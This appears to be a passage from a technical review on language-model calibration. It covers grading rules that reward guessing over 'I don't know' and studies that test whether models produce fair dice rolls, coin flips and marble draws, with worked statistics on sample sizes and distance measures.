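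If a model gets ten of 500 questions wrong but claims to be 100% certain of every answer, its ECE is only 0.02, even though it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A better model might give low confidence to four of the ten wrong answers. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors it would flag in general is about 12% to 74%. If 1% of the answer key is wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, five of the ten answers marked wrong are actually right.

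Harder questions would produce more errors, but confidence on hard questions may be a poor guide to confidence on easy ones. Hard questions are also more difficult to check. Humanity's Last Exam now has a continually revised version, intended for when leading models score as high as the original's faulty questions allow.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Benchmarks also affect the behaviour they measure, because developers train models to do well on them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this encourages confident falsehoods. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Under this scoring, a model with no information about someone's birthday should still name a date, since it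 will be right about once in 365 attempts. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

The 2024 SimpleQA results show how much the grading rule matters. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o is more accurate, but if a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude scores −7.2. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the question writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Under this rule, all eight models that Wei and colleagues tested score below zero, which is what a program that always wrote "I don't know" would score.

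Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark's instructions tell the model how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. Researchers can then test whether the model changes its behaviour appropriately as the threshold changes, without asking it for a probability.

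Testing one threshold shows only whether the model treats its confidence as above or below $t$, so testing many gives more information. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds $t$, and a researcher multiplies the points at each threshold by $1-t$ and averages them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer then earns $c - c^2/2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2/2$. This score equals $(1-L)/2$, where $L$ is the $n=1$ ECUAS loss of Estienne and colleagues, so the model does best by using its honest confidence.

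Kalai and colleagues also argue that some false statements arise before any benchmark affects training. They prove that a base model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, minus correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

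One of the correction terms measures miscalibration, and training on text tends to make it small. It compares the total probability the model assigns to a certain set of outputs with the total probability of those outputs in the training text, which is closer to distributional calibration than to confidence in an answer. A model can avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then its outputs no longer match the distribution of its training text.

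The point about grading is mathematically simple and hard to dispute. It is less certain how much it explains about real models, because the paper's evidence is proofs and a survey of grading rules, with no experiment in which new rules reduced false answers. Not everyone is moving towards rewarding "I don't know". On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models not to abstain on SimpleQA Verified, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. The change makes sense for comparing how many facts models can recall, but the scores no longer show whether a model would have declined the right questions.

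Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence separately, but this doesn't help a user who sees only the answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model can get nearly every answer wrong, and that user would still read a series of false statements.

### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model families and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review does not cover reports for the GPT-6 models, which came later.

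The missing calibration results would often be easy to produce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration measures need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and many benchmarks already supply the mark. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

Outside organisations report some calibration results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam among the six tests in its Risk Index, which ranks models by dangerous behaviour. Scale Labs' leaderboard has included calibration errors since 2025, but not for every model. When Sonnet 5.5 entered in fourth place, its listing gave an accuracy of 46.12% but omitted its calibration error.

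## What a fair die can show that a benchmark cannot

For an ordinary question, a researcher can check the answer but not the probability that the model should have given it. For a fair die, the right probability of each face is 1/6, even though nobody knows the next roll. The die is the simplest known-probability task, meaning one whose correct probabilities follow from its description or from reliable statistics. The argument for testing language models on such tasks has two premises and a conclusion:

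1. The prompt fixes the correct distribution over the possible outcomes.
2. A calibrated model's outputs follow that distribution.
3. Therefore a gap between the two, even on a single prompt, is a measured error.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) states the second premise as an assumption about how models should behave. In one of its examples, someone draws blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. A model completing the sentence should give "red" a probability of 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. That one prompt is enough to show an error of 49.4 percentage points. On a factual question, a wrong answer given with 99.7% confidence would prove very little, because a calibrated model also makes such mistakes occasionally.

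Errors on different prompts don't cancel either, if the researcher measures each gap before averaging. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "flip a coin" and 0.1 after "toss a coin". Each is 0.4 away from the correct 0.5, so the average gap is 0.4. Averaging the outputs first would give 0.5 and hide both errors. The formal account of coin simulation in *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) can hide errors in this way, because it averages a model's outputs over all the prompts an observer might use. This model would pass if the observer used the two prompts equally often.

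### Three requests about one die

A researcher can ask about a die in three ways, and a good model should respond differently to each:

| Request | What a good model does | What the request tests |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the probability of a 2?" | Writes "1/6" every time | Stated probability |
| "The die lands on…" | Gives each face a token probability of 1/6 | Distributional calibration, from token probabilities |
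| "Roll a die" | Names each face in about a sixth of its replies | Distributional calibration, usually from draw frequencies |

The first two requests come from Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* They call the model's response to the first its "Stated Answer" and its response to the second its "Revealed Belief". Concentrated token probabilities are correct for the first request, where the model should put nearly all its probability on "1/6", but wrong for the second, where it should spread its probability evenly over six answers.

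None of the three requests tests confidence calibration, because none requires the model to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. Even "1/6" in reply to the first request is a probability about the die rather than the model's confidence in its answer.

Errors on the first two requests can also be hard to compare. Mondal and colleagues asked for the probability as a multiple-choice question and recorded the chance that the model picked a wrong option. For the incomplete sentence, they recorded the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome and the correct probability. An error of 0.1 on the first scale means the model picks a wrong option one time in ten, while on the second it means one face has a probability of about 0.27 or 0.07 instead of 1/6.

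The second request suits base models, which learn only to continue text. The third suits instruction-tuned models, and a researcher can still read the token probabilities if the reply begins with the face. If the model reasons first, those probabilities may reflect only a choice it has already written down, so Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off before reading them and otherwise relied on draws.

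Draws also depend on the sampling settings. In Simmons's example, a model gives heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49, but the software always picks the most likely token. Every flip then comes up heads, and the total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.5 instead of 0.01.

### When the prompt fixes the odds

The first premise is secure when the prompt gives the odds. Toney-Wails and Wails used two versions of each request, such as "roll a six-sided die" and "roll a fair six-sided die". Most readers would assume the die is fair in both, but only the second version specifies it.

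The reference probabilities for some of the study's other scenarios are harder to justify. One scenario asks the model to throw a dart at a map and name the country it hits. The study gives each country the same probability, about 0.4%, although a real dart would hit Russia far more often than Malta. Another asks the model to pick a Shakespeare play. Without the words "uniformly at random", that could just as well be a request for a recommendation, and always choosing *Hamlet* would be reasonable.

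Careful prompts rule out any basis for the answer other than the numbers. When Lovering and colleagues describe lightning striking a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, they add that the trees were about the same height and elevation, so "spruce" should have a probability of 17/116, or about 15%.

### Guessing a roll

The second premise fails if the model is guessing, since a guesser loses nothing by always naming the same face.

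*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse three distributions a model might aim for. For a coin that favours heads, the first is how often people write "heads" when they describe its flips, which may not match how often it lands heads. The second is the coin's actual odds. The third is the best prediction, which is heads every time.

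Researchers therefore need to word the request so that it doesn't ask for a guess. "Roll a fair die" does this fairly well, and a prompt can also say that each outcome should be equally likely. "The die lands on…" is more ambiguous because the missing word could be a report of a roll or a prediction of one. Wagner and Abend point out that a model trained on predictions would learn to name the most likely outcome. So a gap on the incomplete sentence is weaker evidence of a fault than the same gap on an explicit request for a random draw.

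### Dice in the training text

A base model learns to match its training text, which may not record fair rolls. A novelist may have a character roll a six because the plot needs one. If sixes are more common than other rolls in writing, a base model that favours them is doing what its training rewarded. Wagner and Abend conclude that such a model's probabilities match real events only if the text reports those events faithfully. They cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

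Whether a model that favours sixes is making an error depends on the standard. It is an error if someone has asked for a fair roll, but it may not be one if the model is judged on how well it predicts text. The case for judging it that way is strongest for a base model completing a sentence, because nobody has made a request.

The original training text also can't explain most of the gap in instruction-tuned models. If it were the main cause, base models should be at least as uneven. But West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models were much closer to uniform when picking a random number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared whole distributions on fixed prompts and found that instruction tuning made the choices less uniform in all 15 usable pairs of models. The later training may have its own unbalanced examples, but a developer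 chooses those and can change them.

### Drawing as an action

Another objection is that rolling a die is something a model does, so a bad roll is no evidence of what it believes. Jang and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model "knows" and what it "does", because a model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Mondal and colleagues instead treat the token probabilities themselves as the model's beliefs.

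Philosophers have tried to specify when a token probability would count as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that these probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. It proposes asking the model about a statement and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) discusses a similar rule, which adds the probability of "Yes" to those of other replies with the same meaning. Under either rule, a probability of 0.96 for "4" after "roll a die" does not mean the model is 96% confident that a die will land on 4. To measure that confidence, a researcher would have to ask the model, "Will the die land on 4?"

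But asking a yes/no question about each face is no safer a way to find a model's beliefs about a die than asking it to guess the roll. "No" is right five times in six, so a model that always gives its best answer will say "no" about every face. Under both rules, the model would then count as giving each face a probability of zero, although one of them is certain to come up.

The argument for known-probability tasks doesn't need this dispute settled, because its second premise is about outputs, not beliefs. Outputs matter in their own right when someone can exploit a pattern in them. Gu and colleagues asked models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, and told them to choose every server with equal probability. An attacker who has watched for long enough will attack the server that the agent inspects least, and will succeed with probability

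$$1 - \min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D),$$

where $p_A$ is how often the agent inspects server A, and so on. Equal inspection keeps this at 75%, the lowest possible value. The choices of three Gemini models would have let the attacker succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

### Using a random number generator

A model that can run code doesn't need to produce random numbers itself. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) recommends external tools for any application that needs statistical guarantees. Zhao, Du and Wang nevertheless tested models without tools, which they compare to testing arithmetic without a calculator, because a model that always needs a tool may have learned to talk about randomness without being able to produce it. That is a good reason to study the ability, but casinos and security teams should still use external tools.

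Tools can't handle every request. Baldelli and colleagues give the example of "tell me a random city". The user hasn't said whether large cities should be more likely, and nobody has listed the valid answers, so a generator has no ready-made distribution to sample from. A model could write its own list and choose from it at random, but the list might leave out most of the world's cities.

Tools can also fail in ways that a user may not notice. A random number generator calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The models that Gu and colleagues tested typically wrote code that didn't set a seed. Each request ran in a fresh environment that seems to have supplied a fixed one, so the results were no longer random. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock worked for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow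 the instruction. Some numbers could still come up too often when requests were sent at almost the same moment. When asked to make up their own seeds, the models favoured particular ones, just as they had with numbers.

### From dice to facts

A model's failure to roll a die fairly may reveal nothing about its confidence in facts. A model that has learned the answer to a factual question should concentrate its probability on that answer, but it should spread its probability evenly across the faces of a fair die. Neither kind of calibration implies the other, so nobody should use die rolls to rank models by their factual calibration.

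If a model asked to roll a fair die gives one face a token probability of 0.96, that number cannot be the face's chance of coming up, since no face of a fair die has a 96% chance. A token probability therefore can't simply be read as the chance of whatever the token describes, and anyone who wants to use token probabilities as confidence in factual answers has to check them against factual answers.

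A correct answer has limits too, because textbooks often give the probability of rolling a 2 as 1/6 and a model may recall it. Less familiar numbers make a better test because a model is less likely to have seen them in its training text. For example, Mondal and colleagues describe three biased coins, each five times more likely to land heads than tails. The chance of heads is 5/6 for each coin, so the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads are about 0.5%, 6.9%, 34.7% and 57.9%.

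### Reading the gap from token probabilities

When token probabilities are available, a single request gives the model's whole distribution, with no sampling error. The researcher can then subtract 1/6 from each face's probability to find exactly how much it differs from a fair die's.

The result still depends on how the researcher counts tokens. The same outcome can appear as "4", "four" or "Four", so the researcher has to add those probabilities together. Lovering and colleagues did this for versions of their colour words with capital letters or leading spaces. Some probability also goes to tokens that aren't outcomes, such as "The". Suppose a model gives each face a probability of 0.05 and other tokens a total of 0.70. Mondal and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the valid outcomes to add up to 1, which would make this model look exactly fair. If the other tokens count as a seventh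 outcome, the model's total variation distance from a fair die is 0.70. Lovering and colleagues report the total probability of the valid outcomes separately, and suggest that the split among them becomes meaningful when the total is above about 0.75.

Providers may also reveal only part of the distribution. OpenAI and DeepSeek showed Toney-Wails and Wails only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which is enough for a die but not for a deck of 52 cards. A card such as the queen of hearts also takes several tokens to name, and the interfaces gave probabilities only along the sequence the model produced.

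### How many draws a test needs

Without token probabilities, a researcher has to count draws, and chance affects the counts. Suppose a model gives one face a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.15. On average, 60 draws would produce 15 of the favoured face and 9 of each other face, compared with 10 of each from a fair die.

The usual test for such counts is the chi-square test. It adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O_k$ and the expected counts $E_k$, after dividing each by the expected count:

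$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}.$$

With six outcomes, the chi-squared statistic for a fair die exceeds 11.07 only about 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects fairness above that value. If the biased model's 60 draws came out exactly as expected, with 15 of one face and 9 of each other face, the statistic would be only $5^2/10 + 5 \times 1^2/10 = 3$. Chance variation adds about 5 on average, which brings the total to about 8, still below the threshold. With 60 draws, the test detects this bias only about 22% of the time. Even a fair die shows at least one face 15 or more times in over a third of all sets of 60 rolls.

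More draws help because the part of the statistic that comes from the bias grows in proportion to their number $N$. If $q_k$ is the model's probability for face $k$, that part is

$$N\sum_k \frac{(q_k - 1/6)^2}{1/6} = 0.05N.$$

If a model gives one face a probability of 0.25 and the other five 0.15 each, a chi-square test at the 5% level needs about 257 draws to detect the bias 80% of the time. This number is $12.83/0.05$, where 12.83 is the approximate noncentrality parameter required for six outcomes and 0.05 is the amount each draw adds to it. Halving the bias, so that the favoured face has a probability of about 0.21, would quadruple the number of draws to more than 1,000. Extreme biases need far fewer, and ten 4s in a row are already convincing evidence.

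Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 draws from each distribution, and criticise a 2024 study led by Jia Gu for taking only 100. With 100 draws, a test would detect the bias in the die above about 36% of the time. They also object that the earlier study asked for all the numbers in one reply. The chi-square test assumes independent draws, but each number in a list can depend on the ones before it. A model that writes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 ten times gets a chi-square value of 0, which is a perfect result, even though the sequence is predictable. Requesting each number separately avoids this problem.

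### Sample size and the verdict

The result of a pass/fail test depends on both the size of the bias and the size of the sample. A model might give one face a probability of 0.18 and each of the others 0.164. Hardly anyone would notice this bias in a board game, and a test with 60 draws would almost always miss it. A test with about 10,000 draws would detect it 80% of the time. With 100,000 draws, the model would almost certainly fail, the same result as for a model that always rolls a 4.

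Zhao and colleagues used a stricter 1% level because a sample of 1,000 makes small deviations statistically significant. For the model that gives one face a probability of 0.25, this raises the number of draws needed from about 257 to about 358, but with a large enough sample the test will still reject any model that isn't exactly fair.

The distance between the model's distribution and the fair one doesn't depend on how many draws anyone takes. An estimate of it does, but only because of sampling noise. Zhao and colleagues describe the expected error in separate requests as a fixed mismatch plus a noise term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. These are the approximate figures for the model with one face at 0.25, using total variation distance:

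| Draws | Chance that the test detects the bias (5% level) | Average measured distance, biased model | Average measured distance, fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22% | 0.141 | 0.114 |
| 257 | 80% | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.083 | 0 |

As the number of draws grows, the measured distance settles at 0.083, while the chance of failing the test approaches 1. Small samples inflate the distance, for the same reason they inflate expected calibration error. Even a fair die would be expected to give a distance of 0.11 from 60 draws. Researchers who report a distance from draws should therefore also report the average distance a fair die would produce with the same number of draws.

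### Choosing a distance

Researchers in this field use several distances, and they can rank the same models differently. Here are four models' distances from a fair die:

| Model's distribution | Total variation | Maximum difference | Kullback–Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 at 0.25, others at 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| Face 3 at 0.25, others at 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
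| Faces 1, 2 and 3 at 1/4, others at 1/12 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| Always 4 | 0.833 | 0.833 | infinite | 1.50 |

The maximum difference is the largest gap for any single face. Mondal and colleagues emphasise it because it shows bias towards or against a particular outcome. It can't distinguish the first model from the third, although the third rolls a low number 75% of the time. Total variation distance can, because it equals the largest gap for any set of faces, here 1, 2 and 3. It is therefore the most by which the model's dice could raise a gambler's chance of winning a single bet. The Manhattan distance, which Mondal and colleagues also report, is twice the total variation distance.

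The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log score's penalty for a wrong forecast, becomes infinite if the model gives a possible face zero probability. This is a problem when the probabilities are estimated from draws, because a face that hasn't appeared gets an estimate of zero, and ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculate the divergence in the other direction, from the model's distribution to the target, which is always finite for a die. It is 0.022 for the first two models and 1.79 for the one that always rolls a 4.

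Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Moving probability from face 1 to face 6 adds five times as much to the distance as moving the same amount to face 2, so the first model scores worse than the second, although their biases are the same size. The faces of a die are just labels, so this difference has no meaning. The measure makes more sense for a quantity such as height, where an answer 1 cm off is better than one 30 cm off. Its size depends on the units, so Baldelli and colleagues divide it by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution before combining results from different tasks.

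Total variation distance is the clearest choice for dice, coins and marbles, but published figures are not always on the scale their names suggest. Lovering and colleagues report what they call a Wasserstein distance. In their example, the two options have 51 and 98 items, and a model that puts all its probability on the smaller group scores 0.93. The total variation distance is 0.66. Multiplying that by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.93, the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. When a task has two options and the model gives no probability to anything else, dividing their figure by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the total variation distance.

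## Token probabilities tested on dice and marbles

Most of the evidence from token probabilities comes from two large studies of models released in 2023 and 2024. Those models are far weaker than today's, but their developers let researchers read the probabilities directly. Smaller tests have since found similar faults in models up to GPT-5.2.

### Completing a sentence about a die

Mondal and colleagues gave each model a short text about a die that is equally likely to land on any face. The text ended with "The die lands on face", and they read the probability the model gave each possible number. They chose open models that were among the best of their size in May 2024, from the 6-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 to Qwen2-72B and Mixtral 8x22B. The paper counts twelve models but reports results for eleven, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Each model completed texts in more than 500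 settings, which varied the number of dice, the number of faces, the bias of coins and the labels of options.

For a single die, the largest error on any face ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 in the base versions and from 0.06 to 0.33 in the tuned ones. These figures apparently average over dice with four to twelve faces. On a six-sided die, an error of 0.17 could double the probability of one face. In most settings, the favoured face was 1.

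Mondal and colleagues conclude that the base versions were always at least as good as the tuned ones, but their appendix shows a few exceptions. On a single die, the largest error was slightly smaller for the tuned versions of Yi-1.5-34B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Total variation distance, which takes every face into account, fits their conclusion better. It averaged 0.15 for the base versions and 0.23 for the tuned ones, and only Mixtral 8x22B improved with tuning.

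The tuned versions also answered a multiple-choice question about the probability of rolling a given face. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B always chose the right option, although their token probabilities for the roll itself were off by 0.10 and 0.08 on the worst face. Only the larger models fit Mondal and colleagues' description of the stated answers as almost always correct. Five of the six smallest picked a wrong option more than half the time, and many of the smaller models did poorly on both the question and the roll. For the sum of two dice, even Llama 3 70B was wrong every time.

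### The effect of an earlier roll

In another version of the task, the text included the result of an earlier roll and made clear that it did not affect the next one. The correct distribution was therefore unchanged, but every model did worse. The table gives the average and range, across the eleven models, of the largest error on a single outcome.

| Number to predict | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
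|---|---|---|
| A single roll | 0.11 (0.06–0.17) | 0.14 (0.06–0.33) |
| A second, independent roll | 0.21 (0.13–0.41) | 0.32 (0.13–0.68) |
| The sum of both rolls | 0.09 (0.07–0.16) | 0.17 (0.07–0.35) |

The probability for the second roll either concentrated around the earlier number or shifted away from it, depending on the model and the number. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect than smaller ones.

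In the last row, the models had to predict the sum of the two rolls, so the earlier number mattered. The base versions used it about as accurately as they predicted a first roll, which suggests that their difficulty was in ignoring an irrelevant number. With two dice in each roll, though, the average error on the sum rose to 0.21, so their arithmetic with earlier rolls was reliable only in the simplest case.

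Mondal and colleagues report that an earlier roll also made the stated answers much worse. For a single die, however, their appendix shows almost no change in the average error rate, which was 44% without the earlier roll and 43% with it. The two models that made no mistakes without the earlier roll did get worse, with Llama 3 70B choosing wrong options 20% of the time and Qwen2-72B 13%.

### Partial information about a roll

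Token probabilities were more accurate than stated answers on some tasks that included partial information about the result. In one task, a four-sided die has landed on an even number greater than 2, so it must be 4. Eight of the eleven models gave 4 a token probability of at least 88%. But when the models had to choose the right probability from a list, ten of the eleven picked a wrong option at least 95% of the time. Random guessing would have done better, so something in the question probably led them to a particular wrong answer. The exception was Yi-1.5-34B, which always chose the right option but gave 4 a token probability of only 60%.

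This comparison needs some caution because the stated answers come from the tuned versions, while the token probabilities seem to come from the base ones. But that difference can't explain most of the gap, because on this kind of task, with dice of various sizes, the average error in token probability was 0.27 for the base versions and 0.33 for the tuned ones.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that token probabilities handle partial information better, but their appendix contains a counterexample. When the text ruled out only the first face, the base versions' average error rose to 0.32, three times the error with no information. By contrast, eight of the eleven tuned versions chose the right stated probability at least 96% of the time. Neither way of asking was consistently better, so a researcher who used only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about some tasks.

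### Biased coins and labelled options

The question about three biased coins, each five times more likely to land heads than tails, tests whether a model uses the odds in the text. The probability of three heads is 57.9%, compared with 12.5% for fair coins. If a model gave the distribution for fair coins, its largest error would be 0.45. The base versions' average error was 0.34, up from 0.13 when the coins were fair. Yi-1.5-34B and Qwen2-72B had errors of 0.48 and 0.50, so they would have done better by treating the coins as fair. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on three fair coins, with an error of 0.02, but its error on the biased ones was 0.31. Its success with fair coins may come more from familiar examples than from calculation.

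When a text described a random choice between equally likely options A, B, C and D, the models favoured A by more than they had favoured face 1 of a die. Multiple-choice tests use the same letters, so some of a model's apparent confidence in answer A may be a preference for the letter.

The meaning of a label mattered too. Llama 3 70B strongly preferred "Left" to "Right" when the text listed "Left" first, but did not favour "Right" nearly as much when "Right" came first. If only position mattered, the two preferences would have been equally strong. With several dice, many models favoured totals near the middle of the range or multiples of 10, and their distributions became very uneven once there were more than about 12 possible outcomes.

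Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might have produced better results. They add that this sensitivity would itself be a fault, because rewording doesn't change the odds.

### A bag of marbles

The prompt with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, on which GPT-4o gave red 99.7%, is one example from a much larger test. Lovering and colleagues built three datasets:

- The colour set has 165,000 problems about drawing a marble, a shirt or another coloured object at random. It combines five sentence patterns, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours.
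- The word-problem set has 33,600 problems with other pairs, such as spruces and cedars or nurses and doctors.
- The number set has 4,500 problems that ask for a whole number drawn uniformly from a short interval, for example from 2 up to but not including 5.

They tested eight open models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and four OpenAI models. They told the tuned models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers in the text. This instruction makes it harder to excuse putting most of the probability on a few tokens as a sensible guess, although few models are likely to have had much training on such a task.

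To put the errors in context, Lovering and colleagues scored several simple rules on the same problems. Lower figures are better:

| Rule or model | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the option with the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A random split | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100% on the option with the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 |
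| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 100% on the first option | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The 70% rule beat all twelve models on both sets, although it doesn't account for how much larger the larger number is. The random split also beat them all, because its formula always gives each option between 27% and 73% and so never makes an extreme error. Six models did better on colours than the rule that puts all the probability on the larger number, but none did on the word problems.

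Lovering and colleagues found some combinations of colours and numbers where a model's error was below 0.05, but these were a small minority and differed from model to model. To check whether their five sentence patterns caused the errors, they had GPT-4o write 500 introductions for the problems and 500 new patterns, then retested three of the open models. The introductions hardly changed the errors. The new patterns raised them slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and by about 0.1 for Yi-1.5-9B.

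### What the distance measures

The figures in the table are Euclidean (straight-line) distances between two lists of probabilities, although Lovering and colleagues call them Wasserstein distances. This is because the function they used from SciPy, a scientific software library, treats each list as a single point. The figures are therefore not comparable with Wasserstein distances in other papers.

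This distance also combines two errors, a wrong split between the valid options and probability given to other words. A model could split its probability between the two colours in exactly the right ratio but give them only 50% in total, with the rest going to words such as "of" or "a". With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, it would score 0.37, almost as bad as GPT-4o's average on the colour set. OpenAI's models lost probability to other words on the word problems, where some of them gave the valid options only 46% to 60% of the total. Part of their error of about 0.57 therefore comes from this lost probability. On the colour set, GPT-4o put practically all its probability on the two colours, so its 0.40 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.28.

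### Word order, colour names and number frequency

Swapping the names of the colours can change the probabilities a model gives, so misjudging the numbers can't be the only source of error. In one example, the prompt described 51 purple and 98 white marbles, making the correct probability for the rarer colour 34%. Llama 3.1 8B gave it 69%, but only 3% when the colours were swapped. The same swap lowered GPT-4o's probability from 25% to 10%.

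These preferences were stable across many numbers. For each ordered pair of colours, Lovering and colleagues tried 100 pairs of numbers, half of them with the larger number first. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini assigned most of the probability to purple in all 100 cases. When white came first, it assigned most of the probability to the more common colour in 99 of 100. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour the second option. Related models had similar preferences, which suggests that their training data may be partly responsible.

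A researcher who averaged the outputs over both orders before measuring the error could miss these biases entirely.

Lovering and colleagues also counted how often each number appears in Dolma, a public collection of 3 trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. They compared the difference in frequency between the two numbers in a prompt with the size of the model's error. Base models tended to make larger errors on the colour set when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.61.

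They interpret this as an effect of frequency, but the sizes of the numbers could produce the same pattern. Small numbers tend to be more common in text than large ones, so a big difference in frequency often means a lopsided bag. A model that splits its probability about evenly, as many of the base models did, makes its largest errors on lopsided bags, while a model that puts all its probability on the larger number makes its smallest errors there. The correlations would then have opposite signs even if frequency had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of numbers with the same ratio but different frequencies.

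### The loss of entropy after instruction tuning

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the outcomes, which gives 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 2.58 bits for a fair die. The correct distributions average 0.81 bits of entropy in the colour and word-problem sets and 2.27 bits in the number set.

Across the eight open models, tuning lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 bits on colours, 0.36 on word problems and 1.19 on numbers, leaving the tuned versions with about half the entropy they should have had. On the number set, the most likely number had an average probability of 28% in the base versions, close to the correct 23%, but 66% in the tuned ones. The same number was most likely in both versions in 48% of cases, so tuning often exaggerated an existing preference.

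Tuning also helped by shifting probability onto the valid answers. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B gave the two colours a combined probability of only 54%, while the tuned version gave them essentially 100%. Lovering and colleagues left the base models out of their main calibration comparison because much of those models' error came from continuing the sentence with some other word.

### A comparison with people

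People are poor at producing random choices too. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers play 44 games of matching pennies, of 100 rounds each. In every round the player chose heads or tails, and won if a simple program failed to predict the choice from the pattern of earlier choices. A player who chose at random would win half the rounds. The volunteers won 33%, as did GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4o won 36% and GPT-3.5 won 40%.

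The models' sequences also looked somewhat more random than the people's in a statistical test for patterns. The test found no pattern in 7% of the human sequences, 19% of GPT-4o's and 43% of GPT-3.5's, compared with 98% of sequences from a computer's random number generator. The comparison is rough because there were only ten volunteers, all with technical backgrounds. It also covers only sequences of choices, in which a player can react to earlier rounds, so it doesn't show whether people would misjudge a bag of 98 and 99 marbles.

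### Certainty and probability

Toney-Wails and Wails distinguish whether an answer is valid from whether its probability is right, because the two can be confused when looking at a single token probability. In all ten of the paper's scenarios, GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model gave a valid answer every time, but their average probabilities were too high.

The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the outcome it named, first for a plain request and then for one that added "fair" or a phrase asking for a random choice. Each average comes from five replies.

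| Request | Correct | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0, then 0.999 | 1.0, then 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96, then 0.924 | 0.3, then 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4, then 0.13 | 0.6, then 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, then 0.2 | 0.979, then 0.4 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.36, then 0.028 | 0.6, then 0.6 |

The extra words helped most with the Shakespeare plays and made almost no difference to the coin. They made DeepSeek's choice of card less random, because it settled on the seven of hearts.

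Toney-Wails and Wails call GPT-4.1's result for the month and day nearly perfect because 0.028 is only about 0.025 above the correct probability, but it is also about ten times the correct probability.

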